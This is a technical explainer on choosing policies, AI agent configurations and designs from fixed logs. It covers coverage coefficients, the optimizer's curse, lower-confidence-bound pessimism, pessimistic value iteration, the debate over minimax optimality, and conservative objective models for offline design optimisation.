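# Choosing policies and designs from logged data with penalties on unfamiliar candidates

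## The problem of choosing from a fixed log

Offline selection means choosing a design, a decision rule or an AI agent using only existing records. A hospital might use its past admissions to find a better treatment rule, or a company might use last year's tickets to find a better support agent. A statistical model learns from the records how well past choices turned out, then scores options that have rarely or never been tried. Most of the records cover options close to past practice, so the scores are least reliable for the options furthest from it. Conservative methods subtract an amount, called the conservative penalty, from the score of any option that the records support weakly.

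### What a log holds

A log is a fixed record of past situations, the choices made in them and the results observed. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, write one entry as four items: the input to the system, the system's choice, the feedback on that choice, and the probability with which the system made it. Many logs lack the fourth. An invented entry from a customer-support agent could look like this:

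| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | A customer of three years reports two charges for one order; the payment record shows both |
| Action | Refund the second charge at once (the agent could also have asked for a bank statement or passed the case to a person) |
| Probability of that action | 0.05 |
| Result | 1, meaning that the customer did not write again about the matter within seven days |

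A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the log, and here it refunds immediately in one case out of twenty. A candidate is anything that might now be chosen, whether an action, a design, a policy or an agent configuration (a language model together with its prompt, tools and controlling program).

The entry has no result for the bank statement or for the handover. Swaminathan and Joachims call such logs biased, because the old system's most frequent choices dominate them, and incomplete, because they lack feedback on the other choices. They also point out that if the old system never tried some actions, it is easy to construct cases in which learning from its log stays suboptimal however many entries accumulate.

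*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released a real log of one week of recommendations from the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN. Each row gives features of the user (age, gender, past clicks), the item shown, whether the user clicked, and the probability of showing that item in that position. The shop switched at random between two behaviour policies. One picked items uniformly at random. The other, Thompson sampling, drew a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far and showed the items with the highest draws. In the campaign covering all 80 items, the uniform policy produced 1,374,327 rows with a click rate of 0.35%, and Thompson sampling produced 12,168,084 rows with a click rate of 0.50%. The uniform rows contain only about 4,800 clicks, or about 60 per item, and fewer per item for any one type of user.

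The probability field matters because past choices usually had reasons. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the problem with a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors knew the stone sizes and gave the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, which were easier to treat. An analyst whose log omitted stone size from the situation field would choose the wrong treatment. Random assignment removes this problem, even for unrecorded influences. Recorded probabilities show how random the choices were and let an analyst reweight old results to match a new policy.

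### Three tasks that share the problem

In offline design optimisation, the log is a list of designs with their measured scores. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the area by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), gives proteins, materials and neural-network architectures as typical designs. There is usually no separate situation to consider, so the score depends only on the design. The task is to choose a new design, often from a space far too large to list. A score model, which is fitted to the log to predict how well a candidate would do, predicts each design's measurement. A search procedure then looks for designs with high predictions, but nothing in the search itself keeps it near the designs in the log.

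Policy learning starts from log entries like the support ticket and chooses a whole rule for acting. The score model predicts the result of taking a given action in a given situation. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) gives an example from an advertising company. The situation is a set of user and advertisement characteristics, the action is one of four advertisement designs, and the result is whether the user clicks. The paper uses one week of logged data to predict each design's click rate in each situation. The candidate policy picks the design with the highest predicted rate, and the paper uses the next three days of data to estimate how that policy would have performed.

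Many policies act more than once, so their logs consist of runs rather than single entries. The score model must then predict the total result from the current action onwards, which depends on what the policy does later. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three patterns in offline data: independent entries, runs in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and action, and runs in which the whole history may matter. A support conversation follows the third pattern unless every entry's situation field contains the conversation so far.

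Offline policy selection means choosing among already trained policies using only logged data. The candidates may come from several training methods, each run with several settings. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim as follows. Given a log and a finite set of candidates, a selection method should return a policy whose true value is within ε of the best candidate's, with probability at least 1 − δ over the randomness in collecting the log. The score model here predicts each policy's average total result. Estimating that number from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. Each candidate is a complete way of behaving, so even when the list is short, the log may contain little that resembles some of them.

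### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

The usual check on a predictive model is to hide part of the data during fitting and measure the errors on that part. For an ordinary classifier the check is very good. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, put the standard guarantee as follows: with n held-out examples, the measured error rate differs from the true one by at most

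√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, that is about 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee rests on the images coming from the same source whichever classifier is under test. A classifier that mistakes cats for dogs does not cause more cats to appear.

A policy changes which cases arise. Suppose the support agent's log contains immediate refunds in 5% of tickets, and the score model misjudges the success rate of a refund by 20 percentage points because it has few examples of refunds, but misjudges that of the other actions by only 1 point. Its average error on held-out tickets is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 points. This is a valid measure of the model's accuracy, but only on the old agent's choices. If a candidate policy refunds immediately in 60% of tickets, the same model's average error on that policy's choices is 0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 1 =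 12.4 points.

A policy that acts repeatedly causes a further shift, because each action changes the situations that follow. For example, a customer who has received a refund sends a different message from one who has to find a bank statement. After a few steps, the candidate may face situations that rarely occur in the log, even if each of its actions looked familiar at the start.

Decisions can even get worse as prediction improves. Bottou and colleagues took 2,000 result pages from the search engine Bing on which the existing model gave the top advertisement a low chance of a click, and 2,000 on which it gave a high one. Users clicked the second advertisement on 6.2% of the pages in the first group and 7.5% in the second. Splitting the pages by the model's estimate for the second advertisement reversed the order. Where that estimate was low, the click rate was 5.1% in the first group and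 4.8% in the second. Where it was high, the rates were 18.1% and 15.6%. This is probably because people with something to buy click more on everything, while a popular top advertisement draws some clicks away from the one below.

A new click model that took the top advertisement into account would therefore probably be more accurate. It would also lower the second advertisement's score on commercial searches, so fewer second advertisements would reach the minimum score for a prominent place and more would go in the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expect a net loss of clicks and money. They infer this from logged pages, not a live test, and concede that influences missing from the data could reverse the conclusion.

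### Coverage

Coverage is how well the log represents the situations and actions that a candidate would produce. Jiang and Xie express it as a ratio. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of a policy π's decisions that consist of taking action a in situation s, and let d^D(s, a) be the share of the same pair in the log. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

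A coefficient near 1 means the candidate behaves much like the policy that produced the log. The high-refund candidate has a coefficient of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 if both policies spread their refunds evenly over the different kinds of ticket. A candidate that takes an action absent from the log has an infinite coefficient.

The score model's average error over a candidate's choices is at most C_π times its average error over the log, because no pair has more than C_π times the weight under the candidate that it has in the log. In the example, this bound is 12 × 1.95, or 23.4 points, and the actual average error was 12.4. If C_π is infinite, there is no bound, however accurate the model looks on held-out data.

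A single input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the score model was fitted to, so the prediction there is poorly supported. Counting exact matches in the log is a crude test of support. Jiang and Xie show that if the model's errors have a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few features, the log only has to contain enough variation in those features. A pair that never occurs in the log can then still have decent support. How far a model can generalise in this way depends on the subject. Kim and colleagues note that in protein design, changing one amino acid can shift a property abruptly, so the data may not support a prediction even for a sequence that differs from a measured one in a single place.

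How much coverage a selector needs depends on how it chooses. All-policy coverage requires the log to represent every candidate well, whereas single-policy coverage requires this for only one good candidate. If the selector takes the candidate with the highest predicted score, Jiang and Xie's error bound depends on the worst-covered candidate, because a single badly supported overestimate can determine the choice. Conservative methods can work with single-policy coverage, which is the main theoretical argument for them.

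The stronger condition is often impossible to meet. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and every sequence of actions leads to a different place. There are 1,024 complete paths, so in any log at least one path makes up no more than 1/1,024 of the complete runs. The policy that follows that path has a coefficient of at least 1,024 at its last step. With twenty steps, this lower bound is more than a million. Covering one good policy requires only that the log include plenty of runs resembling that policy, which is plausible if the old system already acted sensibly.

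### Why new trials may be unavailable

When the log has little data on a candidate, the obvious remedy is to run it. Companies do this with A/B tests, which send a random share of users to the new system. Bottou and colleagues list the drawbacks for an advertising engine: the change must be fully implemented first, a test typically lasts a couple of months, and traffic limits how many tests can run. A/B tests are therefore useful for comparing two finished systems but poorly suited to screening hundreds of early ideas.

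In other fields, learning by trial and error can harm people. Jiang and Xie give the examples of clinical trials, online education and customer relations, where people are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, so a learning system would have to make its early mistakes on real patients or students. Kim and colleagues also stress the expense of experiments in drug discovery, where one experiment may be a clinical trial.

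Experimenting costs much more in some businesses than in others, even when the businesses are similar. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) describes a log from the advertising company Criteo in which products were placed at random within a banner. This randomisation cost little, but it costs much more in web search. Trials and logged data can also be used in sequence. Kim and colleagues suggest spending a limited budget on the most informative measurements and then making the final decision offline. They call the purely offline case a "zero-round" version of active learning, the practice of choosing which measurement to take next.

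### Where the work came from

Of these strands, work on advertising and recommendation was the first to use logs on a large scale, because the systems record clicks at almost no cost. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) showed how to learn from an advertising company's logs when nobody had randomised the choices or recorded how the system made them. Bottou and colleagues then framed the problem in terms of causal inference. Swaminathan and Joachims later argued that an unbiased estimate of each candidate is not enough, because some estimates are much less reliable than others, and that a learner should prefer the candidate with the best conservative bound. Most of this work concerned single decisions.

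Reinforcement learning, the study of policies that act over many steps, had its best-known successes using simulators, where a policy could fail millions of times without consequence. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces newcomers to the alternative, algorithms that use previously collected data and gather no more. The hoped-for applications are healthcare, education and robotics. Computational design has also used methods that alternate between fitting a model and measuring a promising new design. The offline version omits the measurements that would reveal an inflated prediction.

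Choosing among finished policies became a subject of its own partly because offline reinforcement learning researchers trained policies on fixed data but chose the training settings by running the resulting policies in the live environment. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argued that this defeats the purpose, and reported that with care over the training algorithm and the value estimates, logged data alone could rank policies reliably. Liu and colleagues are less hopeful. They find that most papers in the field still tune in the environment, and they prove that in the worst case, picking the best policy from a log takes as much data as estimating a policy's value.

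## Why the highest predicted score misleads, and what subtracting uncertainty gains

A company has logged runs of three configurations of its support agent and must now keep one of them, with no further trials. The log holds far more runs of some than of others:

| Configuration | Successes | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 620 | 1,000 | 0.62 |
| B | 140 | 200 | 0.70 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |

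Assume for now that the company assigned tickets to configurations at random. Each success rate is then an unbiased estimate, meaning that over many repetitions of the exercise, a configuration's estimates would average out to its true rate. Choosing the highest estimate selects C, but that estimate comes from only ten runs. If C's true rate were only 0.60, it would succeed in at least nine runs out of ten about 4.6% of the time.

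### The optimizer's curse

The 4.6% chance applies to each thinly tested configuration separately. If 20 configurations all have a true success rate of 0.60 and ten runs each, the chance that at least one of them shows nine or more successes is 61%. The company would then pick that one and expect a rate of 0.90 or better, although its true rate is 0.60.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. That true value is at least as high as the true value of whichever option won. So the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's true value on average, unless noise never affects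 which option wins.

The gap between the highest estimate and that option's true value grows with the number of options and with the noise. If three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and with thirty it averages 2.04. Doubling the standard deviation doubles these averages, so the gap is more sensitive to noise than to the number of options.

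Real differences between the options shrink the gap, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their original figures contained a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right. The corrected figures for three options, with true values spaced evenly, are:

| Distance between neighbouring true values (in standard deviations) | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
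|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An option can fall short of its estimate and still have been the right choice. In these examples all the estimates are equally noisy, so there is no reason to prefer any option over the one with the highest estimate. Subtracting 0.85 from every estimate would give a more realistic forecast without changing the choice.

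When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the highest one works less well, because the noisiest estimates rank highest too often. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a choice among fixed actions ("arms") with random results. Suppose every arm is truly worth zero, but the log contains only one trial of one arm and many trials of each of the others. The arm with one trial has by far the widest spread of possible estimates, and it can have the highest estimate for that reason alone. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. The same log determines both the errors and the choice, so the chosen arm tends to be one with a large error in its favour.

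Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts from a belief about how well such options usually do, then moves each option's estimate from that belief toward the option's own record, moving it further when there is more data. Suppose earlier configurations averaged 0.60 and the company gives this belief the weight of 50 runs. C's estimate becomes (9 + 30) / (10 + 50) = 0.65, B's becomes 0.68 and A's 0.62, so B wins. If the belief has the weight of only 20 runs, C wins with 0.70 to B's 0.69. The lead changes at a weight of about 24 runs. This remedy removes the disappointment if the prior belief is right, but a company that has never run anything like C may have no good way of choosing that belief. Part of it can come from the options' own records, which is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and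 Winkler used this approach, as did an overlapping paper that appeared a year later.

### Subtracting a margin

Conservative methods take a different route. They need no belief about typical configurations, only a margin for each estimate that reflects how much data lies behind it. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the guarantee for held-out accuracy, supplies such a margin for any result between 0 and 1. For K candidates, where candidate c has n runs, the margin is

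m(c) = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

The K makes the statement hold for the whole list. Each estimate misses the true value by more than its margin with probability at most δ/K, so the chance that any of the K estimates does so is at most δ. With K = 3 and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Configuration | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
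| C | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

(For C the formula gives an upper bound of 1.39, but a success rate cannot exceed 1.)

The estimate minus the margin is called a lower confidence bound. The conservative rule picks the candidate with the highest bound, which here is B. C may well be the best of the three, but ten runs are too few to establish that.

The rule comes with a guarantee that takes three lines to prove. Write V(c) for a candidate's true value and V̂(c) for its estimate, and suppose that every estimate lies within its margin of the true value, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let ĉ be the candidate with the highest lower bound, and let c be any other candidate that someone might have preferred. Then

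V(ĉ) ≥ V̂(ĉ) − m(ĉ)
  ≥ V̂(c) − m(c)
  ≥ V(c) − 2m(c)

The first line holds because the estimate for the chosen candidate, ĉ, is too high by at most its margin. The second holds because ĉ has the highest lower bound. The third holds because c's estimate is too low by at most its margin. So ĉ is worse than c by at most twice c's margin. Jiang and Xie prove this bound in much the same way and conclude more generally that the size of the possible shortfall depends only on how far the method underestimates the comparison candidate.

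In the example, B can fall short of A by at most 2 × 0.049, or about 0.10. It can fall short of C by as much as 0.98, so the bound for C guarantees almost nothing.

The same steps give a weaker bound for the rule that picks the highest estimate. Its choice is worse than c by at most m(c) + m(ĉ), so C could fall short of A by up to 0.54. The second term is a problem because it is the margin of the chosen candidate, which the optimizer's curse often makes a candidate with a large margin.

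### Why coverage of one good candidate suffices

The conservative guarantee depends on only one margin, that of the comparison candidate. It holds for all comparison candidates at once, so the company can use whichever one gives the strongest guarantee. One good candidate with plenty of data is enough for a strong guarantee, even if the log covers the rest badly.

If we add 1,000 configurations to the list, each with ten runs and a true success rate of 0.60, about six of them will succeed in all ten runs by luck. The highest-estimate rule will almost certainly choose one of those six. The conservative rule cannot choose any of them, because with 1,003 candidates even ten successes in ten runs give a lower bound of only 0.27.

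The extra candidates have a drawback, because a longer list requires wider margins. A's margin rises from 0.049 to 0.073, and B's rises from 0.109 to 0.163. The lower bounds are now 0.547 for A and 0.537 for B, so the company chooses A instead of B, even though none of the extra candidates could have won. With this log, the switch happens at about 109 candidates. The company could avoid it by removing configurations with few runs from the list beforehand, as long as it looks only at the number of runs and not at the results.

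For policies, the equivalent condition is single-policy coverage, which the previous section introduced. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes coverage of one optimal policy as arguably the weakest assumption that allows the best achievable value to be learned accurately. If the log does not cover an optimal policy, the guarantee still compares the chosen policy with the best one the log covers.

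### Pessimism over many steps

A policy that acts several times needs more than one subtraction. Jin and colleagues' method, pessimistic value iteration, modifies a standard procedure that works backwards from the end of a run. At the last step, the standard procedure estimates the result of each action in each situation and records the highest estimate as that situation's value. At each earlier step, it estimates the immediate result of each action plus the recorded value of the situation that follows, and again records the highest estimate.

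The pessimistic version subtracts a penalty Γ before each choice. At step h, in situation s, it scores action a as

Q(s, a) = estimate of (immediate result + value of the next situation) − Γ_h(s, a)

If results at each step lie between 0 and 1, the total over the remaining steps must lie between 0 and the number of those steps, so the method limits scores to that range. It then picks the action with the highest score and records that score as the situation's value. The penalty must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, it exceeds the estimate's error for every situation, action and step at once. The margins of A, B and C must meet the same requirement.

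Without the penalty, one estimate that is too high by chance late in a run can distort every earlier decision. Suppose the agent first chooses between two routes, and the log contains so many runs of both that this step needs almost no penalty. One route leads to a point where the agent can use A, B or C. The other leads to a single well-tested procedure with an estimated success rate of 0.72 and a lower bound of 0.68. Ordinary value iteration values the first route at 0.90, because of C, so the agent takes it. With pessimistic value iteration, the agent takes the second route, because the first is valued at only 0.59, based on B, which is less than 0.68.

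When there are too many situations to count separately, the penalty must come from a model. Jin and colleagues work out the case in which results and transitions are linear in a known list of features φ(s, a), such as the ticket's type and the customer's history. The penalty is then

Γ(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

where the matrix Λ adds up φφᵀ over all the log's entries for that step, plus the identity matrix. Λ records how much data the log has in each direction of the feature space, and the penalty is large for actions whose features point in a direction with little data. If each pair of situation and action has its own separate feature, the formula reduces to β / √(N + 1), where N is the number of times that the pair occurs in the log. This shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as the Hoeffding margin does. If pairs share features, even a pair that never occurs in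 the log can have a small penalty.

Regret is the true value of the best policy minus that of the chosen one. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the regret of pessimistic value iteration is at most

2 × the sum over all steps of the average Γ_h along the best policy's path

This is the same guarantee as for A, B and C, including the factor of two. The average is over the situations that the best policy would visit, regardless of which ones the learned policy visits.

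Jin and colleagues explain this by splitting the regret into parts. One part comes from estimation errors along the learned policy's path. The method chose that policy for its high estimates, so the policy tends to visit places where the estimates are inflated. If the penalty is large enough that each action's score is no higher than the true immediate result plus the recorded value of what follows, these errors cannot add to the regret. The other part comes from errors along the best policy's path, and no method can remove it. In the linear case, Jin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the regret of any method. Pessimistic value iteration comes within a factor of that limit, and the factor depends on the number of features and steps. If the log covers the best policy's path well, the regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of logged runs.

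The theorem holds even if the behaviour policy explored little or changed while the log was being collected. It requires that each result and each next situation depend only on the recorded situation and action. The kidney-stone log without stone sizes would violate this condition.

Pessimism about a long run can also apply to a whole policy, instead of subtracting a penalty at each step. Jiang and Xie consider penalising a policy according to its coverage coefficient, but that coefficient depends on how situations follow one another, which is unknown. They then describe version-space pessimism, which keeps every value function in the model class that is sufficiently consistent with the log and scores a policy by the lowest value that any of them assigns to it. Its guarantee again depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy. The guarantee can also hold when the penalties of pessimistic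 value iteration are too large to be useful, because it depends on the policy's average features and not on each individual pair. The computation is efficient for linear models but difficult for neural networks, so practical methods such as conservative Q-learning lower the value estimates in other ways.

Several groups arrived at these ideas within about a year. According to Jin and colleagues, Buckman and colleagues (2020) had already shown why pessimism matters when a log covers the possibilities poorly, and Jin and colleagues' paper added the general condition on the penalty and the proof of near-optimality. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, list Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) among the other early advocates. The penalty itself was older. Reinforcement learning algorithms that can explore add the same term to the scores of rarely tried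 actions so that the policy tries them more often, while offline methods subtract it.

### The dispute over optimality

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual standard does not single out pessimism as the correct way to choose from a log.

They study bandits in which the log contains a fixed number of trials of each arm, and consider all rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

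estimate + α / √n

A negative α gives the pessimistic rule, zero gives the highest-estimate rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that picks the highest upper bound. The optimistic rule would count C's lack of data in its favour. The standard criterion for comparing such rules is minimax regret, which is each rule's regret in the possible world that is worst for it. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule's worst-case regret is at least of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of the least-tried arm. They also prove that every α between the usual pessimistic and optimistic values achieves this up to a logarithmic factor, so all three rules are practically tied on this criterion.

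In the example, suppose B's true rate is 0.70. If C's true rate is 0.50, choosing C instead of B lowers the rate by 0.20. If C's true rate is 0.90, choosing B instead of C lowers it by the same amount. A criterion based only on the worst case treats these two mistakes as equally bad, and ten runs provide little evidence about which of C's possible rates is the true one.

Xiao and colleagues prove that, with a fixed log, no rule does nearly as well as possible in every individual world, as good algorithms do when they are free to explore. For any rule that is optimal in one world, there is another world in which its regret is arbitrarily many times larger than that of the best rule for that world.

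The choice between the pessimistic and optimistic rules depends on which situations are likely. The pessimistic rule does well if the log contains many trials of at least one good arm. The optimistic rule does well if the log contains many trials of all the arms that are worse than some good one, because those trials let it rule out the worse arms. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 arms. The pessimistic rule had the lowest regret when the log came mainly from the best arm or a nearly optimal one. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret when the log had only a few trials of the nearly optimal arms and many of the others.

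They argue that the first kind of log is more common. Suppose a random subset of m out of k arms has unlimited data and each of the others has a single trial. Pessimism then has a lower regret bound than optimism with probability at least 1 minus one over the number of possible subsets of size m. This is only 1/2 for two arms, but 99.6% for ten arms of which five have unlimited data. The calculation compares upper bounds on regret, not actual regret, and real logs do not come from random subsets. Still, organisations mostly repeat what has worked for them, which should favour pessimism further. The exception would be a company whose well-tested configurations are all old and mediocre and whose new ones are usually improvements. Its log would look like the second simulation.

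The lower-bound rule maximises the worst-case success rate, but it can make the worse choice if the cautious goal is instead to minimise the worst-case regret, which is the most that the company could later find it had missed. Suppose the true rates may lie anywhere in the intervals of the table above. The worst case for choosing B is that B's true rate is 0.591 and C's is 1, a regret of 0.409. The worst case for choosing C is that C's true rate is 0.411 and B's is 0.809, a regret of 0.399. C is therefore slightly better than B by this standard.

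The company does better still if it chooses between B and C at random with roughly equal probability. Its expected regret is then at most 0.20, because the regret in each bad case falls to about half of what it was or less. Jiang and Xie make the same point with a figure of two arms that tie on worst-case regret. The lower-bound rule prefers the arm with the shorter interval, but randomising between the two halves the worst-case regret. They regard the choice between maximising the worst-case outcome and minimising the worst-case regret as a matter of preference that the theory cannot settle. A hospital that would have to answer for a bad outcome probably cares more about the worst-case success rate, while a company testing email subject lines might reasonably care about regret.

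Gabbianelli and colleagues partly defend pessimism. In their view, it adds a guarantee relative to each comparison policy that depends on how well the log covers that policy. By the three-line proof, if the log contained a million more runs of A, the conservative choice could hardly be worse than A, because A's margin would be close to zero. The highest-estimate rule could still choose C and fall short of A by almost 0.49, however much data on A the company had collected.

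Their own theorem extends this to a harder setting, in which an adversary chooses the rewards in each of n rounds and the learner sees only the reward of the action that a fixed behaviour policy took. Their algorithm adjusts the importance weights slightly, which lowers its reward estimates, especially for rarely taken actions. If the behaviour policy takes A, B and C in the proportions of the example, and the algorithm is tuned for each comparison, the bound on total regret is about 1.6 units relative to always choosing A, 3.5 relative to B and 15.6 relative to C, where one unit is √(n ln 3). Without the adjustment, the standard analysis gives about 22 units relative to each of them, because the action taken least often determines the bound. Gabbianelli and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether pessimism is the best approach.

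This defence is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results. In their worst case, the best arm is also the least tried, so a guarantee that depends on that arm's coverage is very weak. They also propose a criterion that weights each possible world by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value there, and pessimism is optimal under that criterion. It penalises a rule only lightly for missing a best arm that the log barely contained. That seems a fair standard for someone who must justify a decision from the records, but it builds in the preference for well-documented options.

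### When the margins are wrong

Both sides of this dispute assume that the margins are valid. The proof shows what happens if they are not. Suppose the chosen candidate's estimate is too high by its margin plus an extra amount e. The first line of the proof then loses e, and so does the guarantee:

V(ĉ) ≥ V(c) − 2m(c) − e

An overestimate matters for every candidate, because the rule might choose any of them, whereas an underestimate matters only for the comparison candidate. The rule also tends to choose candidates whose margins are too small, because their lower bounds are inflated. Errors in the margins thus bring back the optimizer's curse.

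Counting dependent data as independent can make the margin too small. Suppose each of C's ten runs contains 40 graded steps, and an analyst treats the log as 400 independent trials with 360 successes. The margin shrinks from 0.49 to 0.08, the lower bound rises to 0.82, and C wins easily. But if the steps within a run mostly succeed or fail together, the log still provides only about as much evidence as ten independent trials.

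The lower bound can also mislead because its margin covers only random variation. Suppose the company sent B mostly easy tickets instead of assigning them at random, and B's true success rate over all tickets is 0.55. With 200 runs, B's lower bound of 0.59 is too high by 0.04. With 20,000 runs and the same observed success rate, the margin would be only 0.01 and the lower bound 0.69, which is too high by 0.14. More data of the same kind makes the error worse because the margin shrinks while the bias stays the same. An error that affects all candidates equally is less harmful. If the company's measure of success overstates every configuration's success rate by 0.10, the forecast is wrong but the choice stays the same.

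Score models based on neural networks are harder still, because nobody has a reliable formula for their margins. A common workaround is to use the network's last layer as the features φ and apply the linear penalty to them. Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the theoretical guarantee. The network learned those features from the same log, and nothing ensures that the true values are linear in them. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by an independent researcher, warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary network features can produce misleading confidence. He suggests fitting the linear model and checking whether its errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps. If they do, the features are inadequate. He also considers offline learning with a wrong model poorly understood, because the error then combines the effects of the model's limitations,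 lack of data and lack of coverage, and no sharp account exists of how the three trade off.

Even when the penalty has the right shape, its size can determine which candidate the rule picks. If all three margins in the example are multiplied by a common factor, the rule picks C when the factor is below about 0.53, B when it is between 0.53 and 1.32, and A when it is above 1.32. Raising the company's confidence level from 95% to 99.9% moves the choice from B to A. The confidence level fixes the factor for a Hoeffding margin, but in Jin and colleagues' linear penalty, β contains a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so users of the method must choose its value.

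## Conservative score models for choosing designs

The company in the last section could attach a margin to each of three configurations, but a chemist looking for a new material has too many candidates to list, and the log contains almost none of them. The score model is also usually a neural network, and nobody has a reliable formula for the margin of a neural network. Some researchers therefore train the score model itself to be cautious, by giving low scores to designs that a search would otherwise wrongly prefer.

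### How a search finds inflated scores

The usual search is gradient ascent. It starts from a logged design, finds the direction in which the predicted score f̂ rises fastest, and moves the design a small step that way:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇f̂(x_t)

Here η sets the size of the step. An invented example with a single design variable shows what can go wrong. Suppose the true score is 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2 with a score of 4. The log covers values of x evenly from 0 to 1, and the score model is the best-fitting straight line, 3x + 1/6. This line is off by at most 0.17 anywhere in the logged range, so a held-out check would rate it highly. With η = 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to x:

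| Steps from the best logged design | x | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 5.87 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 12.17 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 16.0 | 48.17 | −192.00 |

The first few steps improve the true score. After that, the true score collapses while the predicted score keeps rising, and a user who has only the log cannot tell when to stop.

Real designs have dozens or thousands of variables, and the workable ones often fill only a thin region of the design space. Many directions lead out of that region, and the search follows those in which the model overestimates the score. This is the optimizer's curse with unlimited candidates, which Kim and colleagues call objective hacking.

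### Training the penalty into the model

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, turned the search against itself. Their training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of logged designs with their measured scores.
2. From each one, take 50 ascent steps on the current score model. The endpoints are designs that a search would now propose.
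3. Adjust the model to lower its predictions at the endpoints and raise them at the logged designs, while keeping the latter close to the measured scores.
4. Draw a new batch and climb again, because the adjusted model leads to different endpoints.

The loss that the model minimises is

α × (average f̂ at the endpoints − average f̂ at the logged designs) + ½ × average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the logged designs

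where y is the measured score and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second average inside the bracket prevents the model from simply lowering every prediction, since adding the same constant everywhere leaves the bracket unchanged. Trabucco and colleagues adapted this loss from conservative Q-learning, a method for policies that act over many steps.

A suitable α depends on the scale of the scores, so they replaced it with a limit τ on the gap:

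minimise ½ × average of (f̂(x) − y)², subject to: average f̂ at the endpoints − average f̂ at the logged designs ≤ τ

During training, α rises when the gap exceeds τ and falls when the gap is smaller. Trabucco and colleagues first rescale the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so τ has the same meaning in every task. They use τ = 0.5 for designs made of continuous numbers and τ = 2.0 for sequences of letters.

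In the straight-line example, 50 search steps on a line with slope b move x by 5b and raise the predicted score by 5b². If τ is half a standard deviation of the logged scores, or about 0.43, the slope must fall from 3 to at most 0.29. The search from x = 1 then stops near x = 2.5, where the true score is 3.8. The smaller slope also makes predictions inside the log worse. At x = 1, the model now predicts 1.8, while the true score is 3. A neural network can avoid some of this damage because, unlike a line, it can bend between the logged designs and the endpoints. But the limit applies whether or not the predicted gains are real. If the true score had kept rising along the original line, the search would have stopped in nearly the same place and missed most of the gain.

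The final search starts from the best logged design and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training. More steps could take it beyond the region where training had lowered the predictions. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score during the search and found that designs from plain gradient ascent did well at first and then deteriorated, as in the table above, while those from the conservative model stayed near their best score.

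They also found that larger values of τ made the search more stable within the range they tried. This is surprising because a larger τ permits more optimism. The check relied on true scores, so a user with only a log could not repeat it.

### What the lower-bound result covers

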